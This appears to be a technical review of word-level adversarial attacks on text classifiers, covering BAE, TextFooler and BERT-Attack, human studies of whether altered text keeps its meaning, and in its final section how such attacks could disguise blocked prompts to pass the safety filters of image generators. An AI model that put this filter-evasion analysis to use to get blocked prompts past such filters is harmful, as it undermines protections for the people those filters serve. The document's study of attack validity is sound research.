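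| Dataset | Average words | Before | TextFooler | BAE-R | BAE-I | BAE-R/I | BAE-R+I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 10 | 96.0 | 30.0 | 36.0 | 20.0 | 11.0 | 14.0 |
| Yelp | 12 | 95.0 | 27.0 | 31.0 | 25.0 | 16.0 | 12.0 |
| IMDB | 18 | 85.0 | 32.0 | 46.0 | 31.0 | 22.0 | 16.0 |
| MR | 20 | 85.28 | 30.74 | 44.05 | 32.05 | 20.34 | 19.21 |
| MPQA | 3 | 90.66 | 36.23 | 43.87 | 33.49 | 24.53 | 24.34 |
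| Subj | 23 | 97.0 | 69.5 | 77.2 | 74.6 | 64.0 | 58.5 |
| TREC | 8 | 97.6 | 42.8 | 37.2 | 32.2 | 23.6 | 20.2 |

The MR test set has 1,067 texts, but the Amazon, Yelp and IMDB sets have only 100 each, so a gap of two or three points on those three means little. TextFooler's result on MR is much weaker in this comparison than in its own paper, where it reduced BERT's accuracy to 11.5%. A stricter similarity threshold here may explain the difference.

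On the MR dataset, replacement alone (BAE-R) lowered BERT's accuracy from 85.28% to 44.05%, while TextFooler lowered it to 30.74%. BAE-R was the weaker attack against BERT on six of the seven datasets. The modes that combine replacement with insertion beat TextFooler on all seven, and BAE-R+I lowered accuracy on MR to 19.21%. But these modes can make more changes than TextFooler, so comparing BAE-R with TextFooler is a fairer test of whether BERT's candidates are better than synonyms.

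Much of BAE's strength comes from insertion. On MR, 24.3% of the test sentences were successfully attacked by BAE-R/I but not by replacement alone, while 12.9% were successfully attacked by BAE-R/I but not by insertion alone. BAE's success also depends on how many words it can change. On TREC, the classifiers held up fairly well until the attack could change about 20% of the words, and raising the limit beyond 40 to 50% helped little. The questions are so short that 50% is only three or four words.

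People who use BAE through a software library may not get insertion. TextAttack implements only BAE-R, and OpenAttack supports all four modes but turns insertion off by default. Against BERT, BAE-R was the weakest of the four modes on every dataset.

BAE remains a common baseline. *destroR* (Ahmed, Shareen and colleagues, 2025) used it on Bangla sentiment classifiers, where it reached a success rate of 54.2%.

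### Why replacement can be weaker against BERT

Garg and Ramakrishnan attribute BAE-R's weakness against BERT to shared parameters. Developers build a BERT classifier by adding an output layer to the trained language model and continuing training on labelled examples, so the classifier starts from the same parameters as the model that proposes BAE's words. If the language model treats two words as interchangeable in a sentence, they may also have similar effects inside the classifier, so swapping them would not change its label.

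The results on other classifiers fit this explanation. Garg and Ramakrishnan also attacked two older kinds of neural network, which share no parameters with BERT, and there BAE-R beat TextFooler in 13 of 14 comparisons. But both networks took counter-fitted word vectors as input, and TextFooler chooses synonyms whose counter-fitted vectors are close to the original word's. To these networks, a TextFooler synonym was almost the same input as the original word. Both patterns could then arise because each attack did worse against classifiers that represent words the same way the attack chooses them. The experiment cannot show how much of the difference comes from BAE being weaker against BERT and how much from TextFooler being weaker against the older networks.

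This makes it hard to predict which source of words would work better against an unfamiliar filter. The answer may depend on how the filter represents words, which an attacker with black-box access normally doesn't know.

### Human ratings

Three annotators per text judged original and altered sentences from three of the datasets, in shuffled order. The altered sentences came from attacks on BERT.

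The annotators first labeled the sentiment of each sentence. They matched the correct label for 90% to 96% of the original sentences, depending on the dataset, compared with 84% to 85% of the BAE-R sentences and 79% to 83% of the TextFooler sentences. BAE-R preserved sentiment somewhat better than TextFooler, but it still changed the apparent sentiment of a noticeable share of sentences, despite the antonym filter.

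They also rated naturalness from 1 (surely altered) to 5 (surely original). On two of the datasets, originals averaged 4.26 and 4.35, BAE-R sentences 3.91 and 3.89, and TextFooler sentences 3.17 and 3.41. This is the clearest advantage of using context. On average, annotators thought BAE-R sentences were likely original and were close to undecided about TextFooler's. Neither question measured whether the sentence kept its meaning, so "The food was cheap" would do well on both as a replacement for "the food was tasty".

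Annotators scored BAE-R+I below BAE-R on both questions in every reported comparison. The sentence encoder gave the opposite ranking. On MR, BAE-R+I had an average similarity of 0.917 and BAE-R had 0.871, while insertion alone scored highest at 0.958. Garg and Ramakrishnan think insertion does well because it keeps all the original words in the same order, and they take the encoder's disagreement with the annotators as a reason not to rely on it. Against BERT, BAE-R had lower similarity than TextFooler on five of the seven datasets, so the paper overstates its results when it concludes that all four modes keep higher similarity than TextFooler.

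### BERT-Attack and later methods

*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) describes a very similar attack, developed at about the same time. It also uses BERT to propose replacements, but leaves the original word in place when BERT makes its predictions. The paper gives the example "I like the cat." If the attack hides "cat", nothing left in the sentence shows that it was about a cat, and "dog" fits just as well. With "cat" visible, BERT's predictions for that position should stay closer to "cat".

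BERT can make predictions for a visible word because some of the tokens it had to predict in training were left unmasked, and some of those were wrong. It therefore had to judge whether each visible word belonged there and what else might. Leaving the words visible also saves time, since one pass through BERT gives candidates for every word in the text, whereas BAE needs a separate mask for each word.

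Leaving the word visible helps only a little. In Chiang and Lee's count, right-sense synonyms among the top 30 candidates rose from 0.08 to 0.14, but antonyms also rose, from 0.06 to 0.09. (Their paper assigns the hidden-word method to BERT-Attack and the visible-word method to BAE. In both original papers and in the code of TextAttack's *Word Swap by BERT-Masked LM*, BAE hides the word and BERT-Attack leaves it visible.) Li and colleagues remove antonyms in sentiment tasks but acknowledge that the remaining candidates can still be antonyms or unrelated words.

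BERT-Attack can also replace rare words, which BERT splits into several tokens. It takes the best 48 predictions for each token, joins them in every combination and keeps those to which BERT assigns the highest probability. A word split into three tokens has 48³ = 110,592 combinations, and TextAttack includes a warning that its version of the attack is extremely slow.

On full IMDB reviews, BERT-Attack reduced a BERT classifier's accuracy from 90.9% to 11.4%, while TextFooler reduced it to 13.6%. BERT-Attack also changed fewer words (4.4% instead of 6.1%) and used fewer queries (454 instead of 1,134). On the short SNLI sentences, it was weaker than TextFooler when both attacks changed the second sentence of each pair, leaving accuracy at 7.4% instead of 4.0%. Li and colleagues suspect that replacing words based on context works less well in very short texts because they give BERT little context.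 Many image prompts are about as short as the SNLI sentences.

Shared parameters may not fully explain BAE's weaker results against BERT, because BERT-Attack also uses BERT to attack a classifier built from BERT, yet it succeeds far more often. Hauser and colleagues found that BERT-Attack had success rates of 79% on news and 93% on Yelp. The difference may come mostly from the similarity check. TextAttack's version of BERT-Attack accepts any text whose cosine similarity to the original is at least 0.2, while BAE's threshold in the same test was 0.936.

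*Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduces a third method, CLARE. It masks words as BAE does, but it can insert a word anywhere and can also merge two neighbouring words into one, such as "New York" into "York". On news texts, it succeeded in 79.1% of cases and changed 6.1% of the words, compared with 63.4% and 7.9% for BERT-Attack. CLARE gets its words from RoBERTa, a later model based on BERT, which worked better than BERT against a BERT classifier. That would fit the shared-parameter explanation, but RoBERTa is also the better language model.

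Some newer attacks have gone back to synonyms. In *HQA-VLAttack*, an attack on models that match pictures with captions, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) reject masked prediction because the blank in "I ___ you" could as easily be "love" as "hate". They take candidates from counter-fitted vectors and use BERT-Attack's method only for words that have no such vector. *PivotAttack* (2026), which attacks models that return only a label, also uses counter-fitted vectors, on the grounds that they separate synonyms from antonyms better.

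## How often the altered text keeps its meaning

TextFooler and BAE use only automatic checks to judge whether an altered text keeps its meaning. Human judges rejected most of the attacks' successful alterations, even on film reviews and news, the kinds of text these attacks were built for.

### Success rates after a human check

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran a pilot study of five word-level attacks in *Evaluating the Validity of Word-level Adversarial Attacks with Large Language Models*. Judges compared each original text with its altered version, with the changed words marked, and scored how similar their meanings were from 1 (completely different) to 5 (identical). The researchers then recalculated the success rates, counting an attack as a failure if the meaning had changed. GPT-4 also scored the texts under the same instructions.

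| Attack | Success rate | After human check | After GPT-4 check | BERTScore | USE similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 99.6% | 11.7% | 13.3% | 95.1 | 86.9 |
| TextFooler | 98.8% | 17.8% | 20.0% | 96.0 | 86.5 |
| Fast genetic attack | 94.3% | 28.8% | 35.3% | 95.3 | 85.8 |
| PWWS | 87.6% | 29.0% | 29.1% | 94.7 | 86.3 |
| A2T | 80.1% | 45.2% | 39.7% | 95.7 | 86.1 |

PWWS takes its synonyms from WordNet, while A2T and the fast genetic attack use counter-fitted vectors, as TextFooler does. The last two columns show automatic similarity scores out of 100. BERTScore compares two texts token by token using BERT's vectors.

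The automatic scores were high for every attack, so they did not reveal the problem. BAE had the highest USE similarity of the five attacks, even though the judges accepted the fewest of its texts.

The exact percentages are less certain than the overall pattern. The judges were five of the paper's authors, and the paper doesn't state which dataset the pilot used, how many texts it covered or what score a text needed to pass. BAE's starting rate of 99.6% is far above the 14% and 32% that Hauser and colleagues measured with TextAttack's strict similarity threshold. The pilot therefore probably used looser settings, which would let through more bad substitutions.

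Zhou and colleagues also ran a larger test on five datasets and three classifiers, with 1,000 texts for each combination. To score the texts, they trained TinyLlama, a small language model with 1.1 billion parameters, on about 12,000 text pairs that GPT-4 had scored. Against BERT on the film-review sentences of MR, TextFooler succeeded on 93.9% of texts. The rate fell to 50.3% when only altered texts with a meaning score of at least 2 counted as successes, and to 16.0% when the minimum was 3. BAE's rate fell from 96.3% to 27.0% and then to 4.9%.

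The result therefore depends heavily on the score required to pass. TinyLlama's scores matched the human scores exactly 86% of the time and were within one point 99% of the time, but a single point can decide whether a text passes.

### Why sentence similarity misses reversals of meaning

A sentence vector combines information from every word, so changing one word usually moves it only a little. Suppose an encoder simply averages the word vectors of a sentence with n words. To keep the arithmetic simple, let every vector have length 1 and be at right angles to the others. Now replace one word with a new word whose vector has cosine c with the old one and is at right angles to the rest. The two sentences share n − 1 words, and their similarity is

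(n − 1 + c) / n.

In a 20-word sentence, replacing one word with a synonym with c = 0.9 gives a similarity of 0.995. An opposite with c = 0.8, which is plausible for ordinary word vectors, gives 0.990. Even an unrelated word, with c = 0, gives 0.950. All three would pass TextFooler's sentence check, which requires a cosine of about 0.88. Raising the threshold to 0.98 would exclude the unrelated word but still accept the opposite.

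Chiang and Lee found the same pattern with the Universal Sentence Encoder, even though it does more than take the average of word vectors. They took news texts that TextFooler had altered and replaced one to ten of the words it had changed with synonyms, antonyms or random words. The similarity scores for antonyms closely followed those for synonyms, and random common words still left the similarity at roughly 0.80 or higher. Because the scores overlapped, no threshold could separate the three kinds of replacement, despite their very different effects on meaning. Chiang and Lee point out that most sentence encoders aren't trained to distinguish sentences that share most of their words.

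Morris (2020), in *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples*, gives an example from SNLI in which the first sentence, "Two bearded men sit side by side", entails the second, "Two men are sitting down". Changing the second to "Two women are standing down" makes it contradict the first, and the classifier correctly changes its label. But the similarity between the two versions of the second sentence is 0.93, high enough that an attack would record the change as a success. Morris calls such a text a second-order adversarial example because the error is in the similarity check, not the classifier.

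Morris was more optimistic about the encoder overall. He ran one attack that replaced words with WordNet synonyms to fool classifiers, and another that replaced words with antonyms to fool the similarity check. At any threshold, the synonym attack succeeded more than twice as often as the antonym attack, so he suggested that most adversarial examples might be genuine. He also found USE to be a better check than BERTScore.

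His comparison probably makes the encoder look better than it is. The antonym attack had to change at least three words, although changing one is enough to reverse a sentence's meaning. The synonym attack also relied on the assumption that WordNet synonyms keep the meaning, which they often don't. When Chiang and Lee examined 26,600 replacements by PWWS, only 20% were synonyms in the right sense, while 75% were synonyms in some other sense. For example, "urge" is a synonym of "recommend", but not in "I highly recommend it".

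Similarity scores partly reflect meaning, but less so for short texts. Zhou and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.64 between USE similarity and their meaning scores on IMDB reviews, which average 234 words. The correlation was only 0.20 on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences that average 10 words, about the length of many image prompts.

### Stricter thresholds

Morris and colleagues tightened TextFooler's checks. They raised the minimum cosine similarity between the old and new word from 0.5 to 0.9, required a sentence similarity of at least 0.98 as measured by a BERT-based encoder, and added a grammar checker, LanguageTool. They chose the two similarity thresholds by asking people to rate substitutions at different levels of similarity.

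Ten people rated each of 100 successful attacks per dataset. They scored their agreement that the changes preserved the original meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives these ratings and the attack's success rate against BERT. MNLI, like SNLI, is a dataset of sentence pairs.

| Dataset | Meaning rating, original | Meaning rating, strict | Success, original | Success, strict |
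|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | not rated | not rated | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI | not rated | not rated | 95.1% | 14.8% |

With the original settings, people were on average unsure whether the altered text kept its meaning. TextFooler changed one film review's "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". With the strict settings, people on average agreed or nearly agreed that the meaning was the same, but the attack seldom worked.

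Removing the word threshold made the most difference, raising the strict attack's success rate on MR from 10.6% to 52.9%. Removing the sentence threshold instead raised it to 28.7%, and removing the grammar checker raised it only to 11.6%. This fits the arithmetic above, since the rest of the sentence doesn't dilute a comparison of two words.

These thresholds may be too strict. Hauser and colleagues object that they exclude many substitutions people had accepted at lower similarity scores. Chiang and Lee found that different forms of the same word, such as "recommend" and "recommends", tend to have more similar vectors than true synonyms do, so a high threshold keeps these forms and discards the synonyms. LanguageTool often misses the resulting errors. When Chiang and Lee put an average of 4.37 wrong verb forms into each news text, LanguageTool reported only 0.97 errors per text.

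Some of the remaining successes are real mistakes by the classifier. For example, BERT changed its label for "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" when "film" became "films", even though the meaning is almost the same. Word-level attacks expose weaknesses in classifiers, but far fewer than their reported success rates suggest.

### Why the original ratings were more favourable

In the original TextFooler study by Jin and colleagues, judges gave the altered MR sentences an average of 0.91 out of 1 for similarity of meaning. Morris and colleagues obtained an average of 3.37 out of 5 on the same dataset, equivalent to 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1. The two studies attacked different classifiers, but much of the gap probably comes from what they asked the judges. Jin and colleagues asked whether the sentences were similar, and people tend to call two sentences similar when they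 share most of their words. Morris and colleagues highlighted the changes and asked whether they preserved the meaning.

Hauser and colleagues focused people even more closely on the changes by showing them one substitution at a time, within a window of 11 words. Only 24% of TextFooler's substitutions and 3% of BAE's received an average rating above "somewhat agree" for preserving the meaning.

From these figures they estimated what share of complete texts were valid, assuming that every substitution in a text must be acceptable and that the substitutions are independent. If 24% of substitutions are acceptable, a text with three of them has a probability of 0.24³, or about 1.4%, of being valid. They averaged over the numbers of words the attacks changed and estimated that about 4% of TextFooler's texts and 1% of BAE's were valid. These estimates may be too low, since the judges in Zhou's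 pilot, who rated whole texts, accepted about 18% of TextFooler's successes and 12% of BAE's, perhaps because a reader can overlook one poor word if the rest is clear.

The largest human study is by Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* They used TextAttack to run nine attacks on sentiment classifiers and asked 378 people about the results, while the original studies had used only two or three judges per task. Some of the questions were:

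| | Original texts | TextFooler | BAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers gave the correct sentiment label | 88.8% | 85.9% | 55.4% |
| Average rating for preserved meaning (1 to 4) | not applicable | 2.47 | 1.70 |
| Readers thought a computer had altered the text | 21.4% | 61.5% | 50.6% |

TextFooler's label result is close to the original study's 92% on MR, but its meaning rating falls between "somehow" and "almost" preserved. A text can therefore keep its sentiment while losing much of its other content.

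Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Elephant in the Room*, point out that changing "good" to "tolerable" leaves a sentence looking much the same but may reverse its sentiment. They therefore require an altered text to be similar to the original and, separately, to keep its label, and they argue that only people can judge whether the label still holds.

BAE's 55.4% is barely better than guessing between two labels, whereas Garg and Ramakrishnan's annotators gave the correct label for 84% to 85% of the texts in which BAE replaced words. The likely cause is TextAttack's version of BAE, which lacks the antonym filter and skips the similarity check on short texts.

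The choice of texts may also have lowered the ratings. Dyrmishi and colleagues sampled evenly across shares of changed words, up to 40% for most attacks, so heavily altered texts were probably more common in their survey than in ordinary use. Readers gave lower ratings for meaning when more words had changed. However, the number of changes had no detectable effect on whether they chose the correct label.

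### How suspicious the texts look

Some altered texts also have to look normal to readers. A fake review, for example, must get past both a filter and the site's visitors. In *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025) asked people to rate film-review sentences from 1 (very confident that a human wrote it without computer alteration) to 5 (very confident that a computer altered it). The average rating was 2.05 for original sentences, 2.24 for TextFooler's, 2.55 for those from an attack that introduced spelling mistakes, and 2.68 for BAE's.

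All of these averages are below 3, the score for "uncertain", so readers tended to think that even the altered sentences were genuine. The difference between TextFooler's sentences and the originals narrowly missed statistical significance, but readers found BAE's sentences clearly more suspicious than the originals. They were very confident that a computer had altered the text in 13% of their ratings of BAE's sentences, compared with 3% for the originals.

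This ranking contradicts the original BAE study, which found BAE's replacements more natural than TextFooler's, and the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues, where readers suspected TextFooler's texts more often. Tonni and colleagues could not explain the difference from the survey. It may partly be because the judgment is hard to make consistently. Of 315 sentences rated by three people each, only 43 received the same score from all three. BAE's main advertised advantage, that its words suit their context, is therefore less certain than its original ratings suggest.

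Tonni and colleagues also found that suspicion ratings had almost no correlation with the usual measures of similarity to the original text, so the ratings are little help in judging whether a text has kept its meaning.

### Using a language model as the meaning check

Because GPT-4 and human judges mostly agreed about meaning, Zhou and colleagues tried putting a language model inside the attack. A TinyLlama model they trained compares each candidate text with the original and scores from 1 to 5 how well it keeps the meaning. The attack sends the candidate to the classifier only if the score is high enough. Otherwise, it tries another word.

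On MR, requiring a minimum score of 3 during the attack reduced TextFooler's success rate against BERT from 90.0% to 58.0%, and requiring a minimum of 4 reduced it to 24.0%. BAE's rate fell from 95.0% to 54.0% and then to 22.0%. Success rates were lower when only the finished texts were scored, and just 16.0% of TextFooler's attacks then met a minimum of 3. An ordinary attack stops at the first word that changes the label, even if that word is a poor substitute. An attack that checks the score as it runs continues searching and sometimes finds a better word.

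But the search may also find texts that the small model wrongly accepts, as ordinary attacks do with USE, so Zhou and colleagues also had GPT-4 score the results. The table shows averages over four attacks on MR, and both rates are shares of all the texts attacked.

| Meaning check inside the attack | Success rate | Success rate after GPT-4 check | Seconds per successful text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each attack's usual checks | 86.2% | 25.6% | 2.9 |
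| USE similarity of at least 0.95 | 4.7% | 3.5% | 7.3 |
| Language-model score of at least 3 | 52.3% | 37.8% | 34.1 |
| Language-model score of at least 4 | 24.5% | 19.8% | 64.9 |

With a minimum score of 3, the attacks produced more texts that GPT-4 accepted than with their usual checks, and about ten times as many as with the strict USE threshold. GPT-4 still rejected more than a quarter of the successful attacks. It was also a lenient judge here, because the small model had learned from GPT-4's scores and may share its mistakes.

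TinyLlama's scores are also partly random, because Zhou and colleagues sampled its answers instead of always taking the most probable one. This randomness may be why BAE's success rate on IMDB rose from 47.9% to 57.5% when they raised the minimum score from 3 to 4, even though a stricter check should make an attack harder. Current language models are far more capable and would probably judge meaning better, but the attack would still have to query one for every candidate.

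In one of the paper's examples, BAE changed "Nice atmosphere" to "Nice too" without the language model. With it, BAE produced "Great atmosphere", which is a reasonable paraphrase. The language model did not prevent every error, and in another review "it really wasn't worth seeing" became "it almost wasn't needed seeing".

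## What changes when the target is a filtered image generator

The attacks described so far target a single classifier, and they succeed or fail based on its label. A filtered image generator contains at least two models, a filter that allows or blocks content and a generator that produces images. An attacker can run TextFooler or BAE against the filter with little modification, but several of the algorithms' assumptions then fail.

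### Two aims

In their survey of attacks on image generators, Zhang and colleagues distinguish two aims. One is to make the picture stop matching the prompt by slightly changing the wording. Researchers use such attacks to test how reliably a generator draws what the prompt describes. For example, *Evaluating the Robustness of Text-to-image Diffusion Models against Real-world Attacks* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether Stable Diffusion still drew the right scene when a prompt contained ordinary typing mistakes.

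The other aim is to disguise a blocked prompt by rewording it so that it passes the filter, while the generator still draws what the original described. The survey's definition is looser, requiring only that the picture contain the concept the filter is meant to block. If a filter blocked cats, any picture of a cat would meet this definition, even if the original prompt described a grey cat on a red sofa.

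A fidelity test looks for altered prompts that produce the wrong picture, whereas an attempt to disguise a prompt from the filter works only if the picture still shows the original subject. If a misspelling of "horse" makes the generator draw a house, the test has found an error, but the disguise has failed.

### Two conditions on two models

Let x be the original prompt, x′ the reworded one and G(x, s) the picture that the generator draws from x with the random seed s. A successful disguise must meet two conditions:

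Filter(x′) = pass and PictureSim(G(x′, s), G(x, s)) ≥ τ.

PictureSim scores how alike two pictures are, and τ is the lowest acceptable score. If TextFooler or BAE attacks the filter, it checks these conditions instead:

Filter(x′) = pass and Sim(x′, x) ≥ ε.

The first condition is the same, but the second compares two texts and does not involve the generator G. Either algorithm could therefore report success when the picture shows something else.

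Text similarity is a poor substitute for picture similarity. Jin and colleagues note in their error analysis that changing "a kid is running" to "a girl is running" can change whether the sentence follows from a description of a scene. The same substitution would also change many of the pictures a generator draws. Two prompts can also share few words and still describe the same scene.

Comparing the pictures directly is also difficult, because a service that blocks the original prompt returns no picture for it. Researchers can instead measure how well the new picture matches the original text, or compare it with a picture that an unfiltered generator makes from the original prompt. Both methods are approximate, and in the second, the unfiltered generator may draw the prompt differently than the filtered service would.

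On current services, Filter stands for several checks. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, a language model checks each request before it reaches the monitor described earlier. That monitor checks the finished picture, which puts the two conditions in conflict. If the monitor would block the original picture, it is more likely to block a new picture that closely resembles it.

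OpenAI's own test used prompts designed to produce disallowed pictures, but most of the prompts that were not blocked produced harmless ones. With the more capable of its two new image models, 21.9% of the prompts led to a block, 77.0% produced a harmless picture and 1.09% produced a disallowed picture that the filters missed. Counting every unblocked prompt as a success would therefore give a success rate of 78% instead of about 1%. These prompts were not necessarily rewordings of blocked ones, so the figures do not measure word-level attacks.

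### Verdicts without confidence scores

TextFooler and BAE delete each word in turn and rank the words by how much the target's confidence drops. *Explain2Attack* (2020) notes that black-box attacks calculate word importance in different ways but all need the classifier's probability for the label. Some services provide this probability. *TextDecepter* (2020) mentions the text classifiers sold by Google, Amazon and Microsoft, but adds that a social media platform that filters toxic posts does not show its users the scores.

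Image services also tend to return only a verdict. In Microsoft's documentation, the response to a blocked image is an error code and a sentence explaining that the safety system filtered it. A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *API Issue*, reproduces a refusal that also gives the content category and the stage of the block. Neither response includes a score that would fall gradually as the prompt changed. Researchers who run an open-source filter on their own computers can read its scores, so an attack that works in the laboratory may not work on a service.

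Suppose a toy filter blocks any prompt that mentions a cat or a dog and returns only "block" or "pass", which we treat as confidences of 1 and 0. The prompt "a grey cat sleeping on a red sofa in sunlight" has ten words. Deleting "cat" lowers the confidence from 1 to 0, so its importance is 1 (or 2 with TextFooler's extra term). Deleting any other word leaves the confidence at 1, so "cat" ranks first and the other nine words are tied at 0.

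The prompt "a grey cat and a brown dog on a sofa" also has ten words, but two of them trigger the filter. The table uses invented numbers to compare the toy filter with one that returns scores.

| Deleted word | Confidence in "block" | Importance | Bare verdict | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.99 | | block | |
| dog | 0.90 | 0.09 | block | 0 |
| cat | 0.94 | 0.05 | block | 0 |
| brown | 0.98 | 0.01 | block | 0 |
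| any other | 0.99 | 0 | block | 0 |

The scores are enough to rank "dog" and "cat" highest. With bare verdicts, every word has an importance of 0, because deleting one animal leaves the other and the verdict stays the same. The attacker might as well choose words at random. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) similarly explain in *LimeAttack* that deletion ranking fails when a classifier returns only labels, because removing a single word hardly ever changes the label.

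*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes a general form of this problem. In its example, a small network reaches its maximum output when either of two inputs is on. If both are on, switching one off doesn't change the output, so a method that tests inputs one at a time rates both as unimportant. The gradient is also zero once the inputs add up to more than the network needs to reach its maximum, so access to the model's parameters would not necessarily solve the problem.

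Deleting words in pairs would reveal "cat" and "dog", but a ten-word prompt has 45 pairs to test, and the test would also fail if the prompt named a third animal.

Bare verdicts also disrupt the replacement step. When no candidate changes the label, TextFooler keeps a replacement only if it lowers the confidence. Suppose a prompt contains "cat" and "dog", and either word triggers the filter. Replacing "cat" alone leaves the verdict at "block" and the confidence at 1, so TextFooler restores "cat". When it later replaces "dog", "cat" still triggers the filter. The attack fails even if both words have replacements that would pass.

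If the filter returns only a verdict, TextFooler can therefore succeed only when changing one word is enough. Garg and Ramakrishnan's pseudocode for BAE keeps whichever candidate lowers the confidence most, but doesn't require the confidence to fall. If every candidate leaves it at 1, the choice is arbitrary. BAE could then keep changing words and might eventually replace both animals, but it would have no information about which replacements help.

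### Prompt length

Jin and colleagues found that their similarity measure was more stable for texts longer than ten words. Gao and colleagues' prompts averaged 9 to 12 words, depending on the dataset, so the similarity score would be least reliable on prompts like these.

Not all prompts are this short. *DiffusionDB* (2022) collects 1.8 million unique prompts that people wrote for Stable Diffusion. The most common lengths were around 6 to 12 tokens, but many prompts were much longer, and some exceeded the model's limit of 75. *A Prompt Log Analysis of Text-to-Image Generation Systems* (2023) gives a median of 26 words for DiffusionDB and 20 for prompts to Midjourney, another image generator.

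The extra words often describe the style instead of the scene. *Words Worth a Thousand Pictures* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) observed that most prompts in DiffusionDB name a subject and then add keywords such as "8k", "cinematic" or "digital art". These keywords can hide a change of subject from a similarity check. If an encoder averages word vectors, as in the earlier example, replacing one word with an unrelated one gives a similarity of 0.90 in a ten-word prompt and 0.96 in a 26-word prompt. A prompt could therefore keep a high score after "horse" was replaced with "chair", if the style words stayed the same.

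### Dependence on the random seed

A classifier normally gives the same text the same score every time, so any change in the score comes from the change in wording. A generator's pictures also vary with the random seed.

Tang and colleagues measured this variation by scoring how alike a set of pictures looks, from 0 to 1. They calibrated the score against human judgments, so that 0.85 or more means high similarity and 0.4 to 0.85 means medium. DALL·E 3's pictures for "a matte orange ball in the center against a pure white background" scored 0.99. Its pictures for "orange ball against white background" scored only 0.68, partly because "orange" could mean the colour or the fruit.

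They also showed people pairs of pictures that a generator had made from the same prompt, using 500 prompts from DiffusionDB and three generators. People rated roughly 20% of the pairs highly similar, 40% moderately similar, 30% slightly similar and 10% not similar at all. If an attack had to produce a picture highly similar to the original from a new seed, about 80% of unaltered prompts would fail the same test.

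Word choice also affects how much the pictures vary. In the same study, pictures varied less when prompts were longer and their words more concrete, and more when the words had several senses. The single-word prompt "saw", for example, gave more varied pictures than "tomato". These correlations were modest, but they mean that a synonym with an extra sense could make the pictures less predictable, even if some of them still showed the right thing.

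If the filter checks the finished picture, its result can depend on the seed too. Suppose it blocks 70% of the pictures from a ten-word prompt, and deleting any one word doesn't change this rate. If an attacker generates one picture per deletion, about three of the ten will pass by chance, and TextFooler will rank the words deleted from those three prompts as the most important. Generating 15 pictures for each version would give an estimate of the block rate, but its standard error of about 12 percentage points would hide most small effects.

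For the same reason, a reworded prompt that passes once may fail the next time. Experiments on disguised prompts therefore often report two rates. The bypass rate is the share of blocked prompts for which some reworded version passes. The re-use rate is the share of successful reworded prompts that pass again with a new seed.

### The cost of each query

TextFooler averages 60 queries per SNLI sentence, which takes little time when the target is a small text classifier. If each query required 15 pictures, the same attack would need 900 pictures for a single prompt. Tang and colleagues got about ten pictures a minute from DALL·E 3, so 900 would take an hour and a half. Stable Diffusion XL took 4 to 5 seconds per picture on one graphics processor, so 900 would take 60 to 75 minutes.

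A query is faster when a text filter blocks the prompt before the generator starts, because the attacker doesn't have to wait for an image. But an image filter needs a finished image, and so does any check that the image still matches the original prompt. OpenAI's image service returns one image per request by default. Developers can request several at once, but the service still has to generate each one.

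Repeated queries may also attract attention. OpenAI recommends that developers include a stable, anonymised user identifier in each request, which would make it easier to link a long series of nearly identical prompts to one person.

### Measuring importance from the pictures

Gao and colleagues adapted the word ranking to fidelity tests by measuring changes in the pictures instead of a classifier's confidence. Let c be the prompt, c∖w the prompt without the word w, and p(picture | c) the distribution of pictures that the generator draws from c over all seeds. The importance of w is

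I(w) = D(p(picture | c∖w) ‖ p(picture | c)),

where D is a divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. A word is important if the generator draws noticeably different pictures without it. This definition needs no label or confidence score, so it works with black-box access.

Nobody can write down these distributions exactly, so Gao and colleagues estimated the divergence from samples of pictures. One of their measures is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). An image encoder, such as the one in CLIP, turns each picture into a vector, and the measure combines three average cosine similarities:

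MMD² = A + B − 2C.

A word's score is A + B − 2C, where A is the average similarity among pictures from the full prompt, B is the average among pictures from the prompt without that word, and C is the average between the two sets. For example, if the prompt is "a red ball on green grass" and A and B are both 0.85, deleting "a" might leave C at 0.85, which gives a score of 0. If deleting "ball" lowers C to 0.55, the score is 0.85 + 0.85 − 1.10 = 0.60, so "ball" ranks far above "a".

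Including A and B accounts for variation caused by the seed. A vague prompt might produce pictures so varied that all three averages are 0.50. The two sets then differ from each other no more than the pictures within each set do, and the result is again 0. Someone comparing only one picture from each prompt could mistake this ordinary variation for an effect of the deleted word.

Another measure uses CLIP to score how well each picture matches the original prompt, then applies a t-test to the two sets of scores. The t-test divides the difference between the averages by its estimated random error. This measure responds only to changes that affect how well the pictures match the prompt, whereas MMD can also respond to changes in style or background. In the experiments, both measures worked well, and the t-test worked better on captions of real photographs.

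A third measure used the vectors of both the altered text and the pictures, and attacks guided by it did little better than random changes on some tests. Gao and colleagues had warned that an attack could raise this measure by changing the text's vector without changing the pictures much. The same can happen when text similarity is used in place of picture similarity.

After ranking the words, the attack misspells the most important one in five random ways and keeps the version with the largest divergence. It continues down the ranking until the divergence reaches a set threshold or the attack hits its step limit. Gao and colleagues used misspellings because replacing whole words tended to change the prompt's meaning.

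With the t-test measure, about three single-character edits lowered the average CLIP score from 27.6 to 23.2 on prompts written by ChatGPT. In human evaluation, 76% to 86% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the dataset and the type of misspelling. An attack succeeded if a judge rated the new pictures more than one point less consistent with the original prompt than the old ones. In a test on 40 prompts, the t-test measure, which uses a sample of pictures, worked better than a measure that used a single picture.

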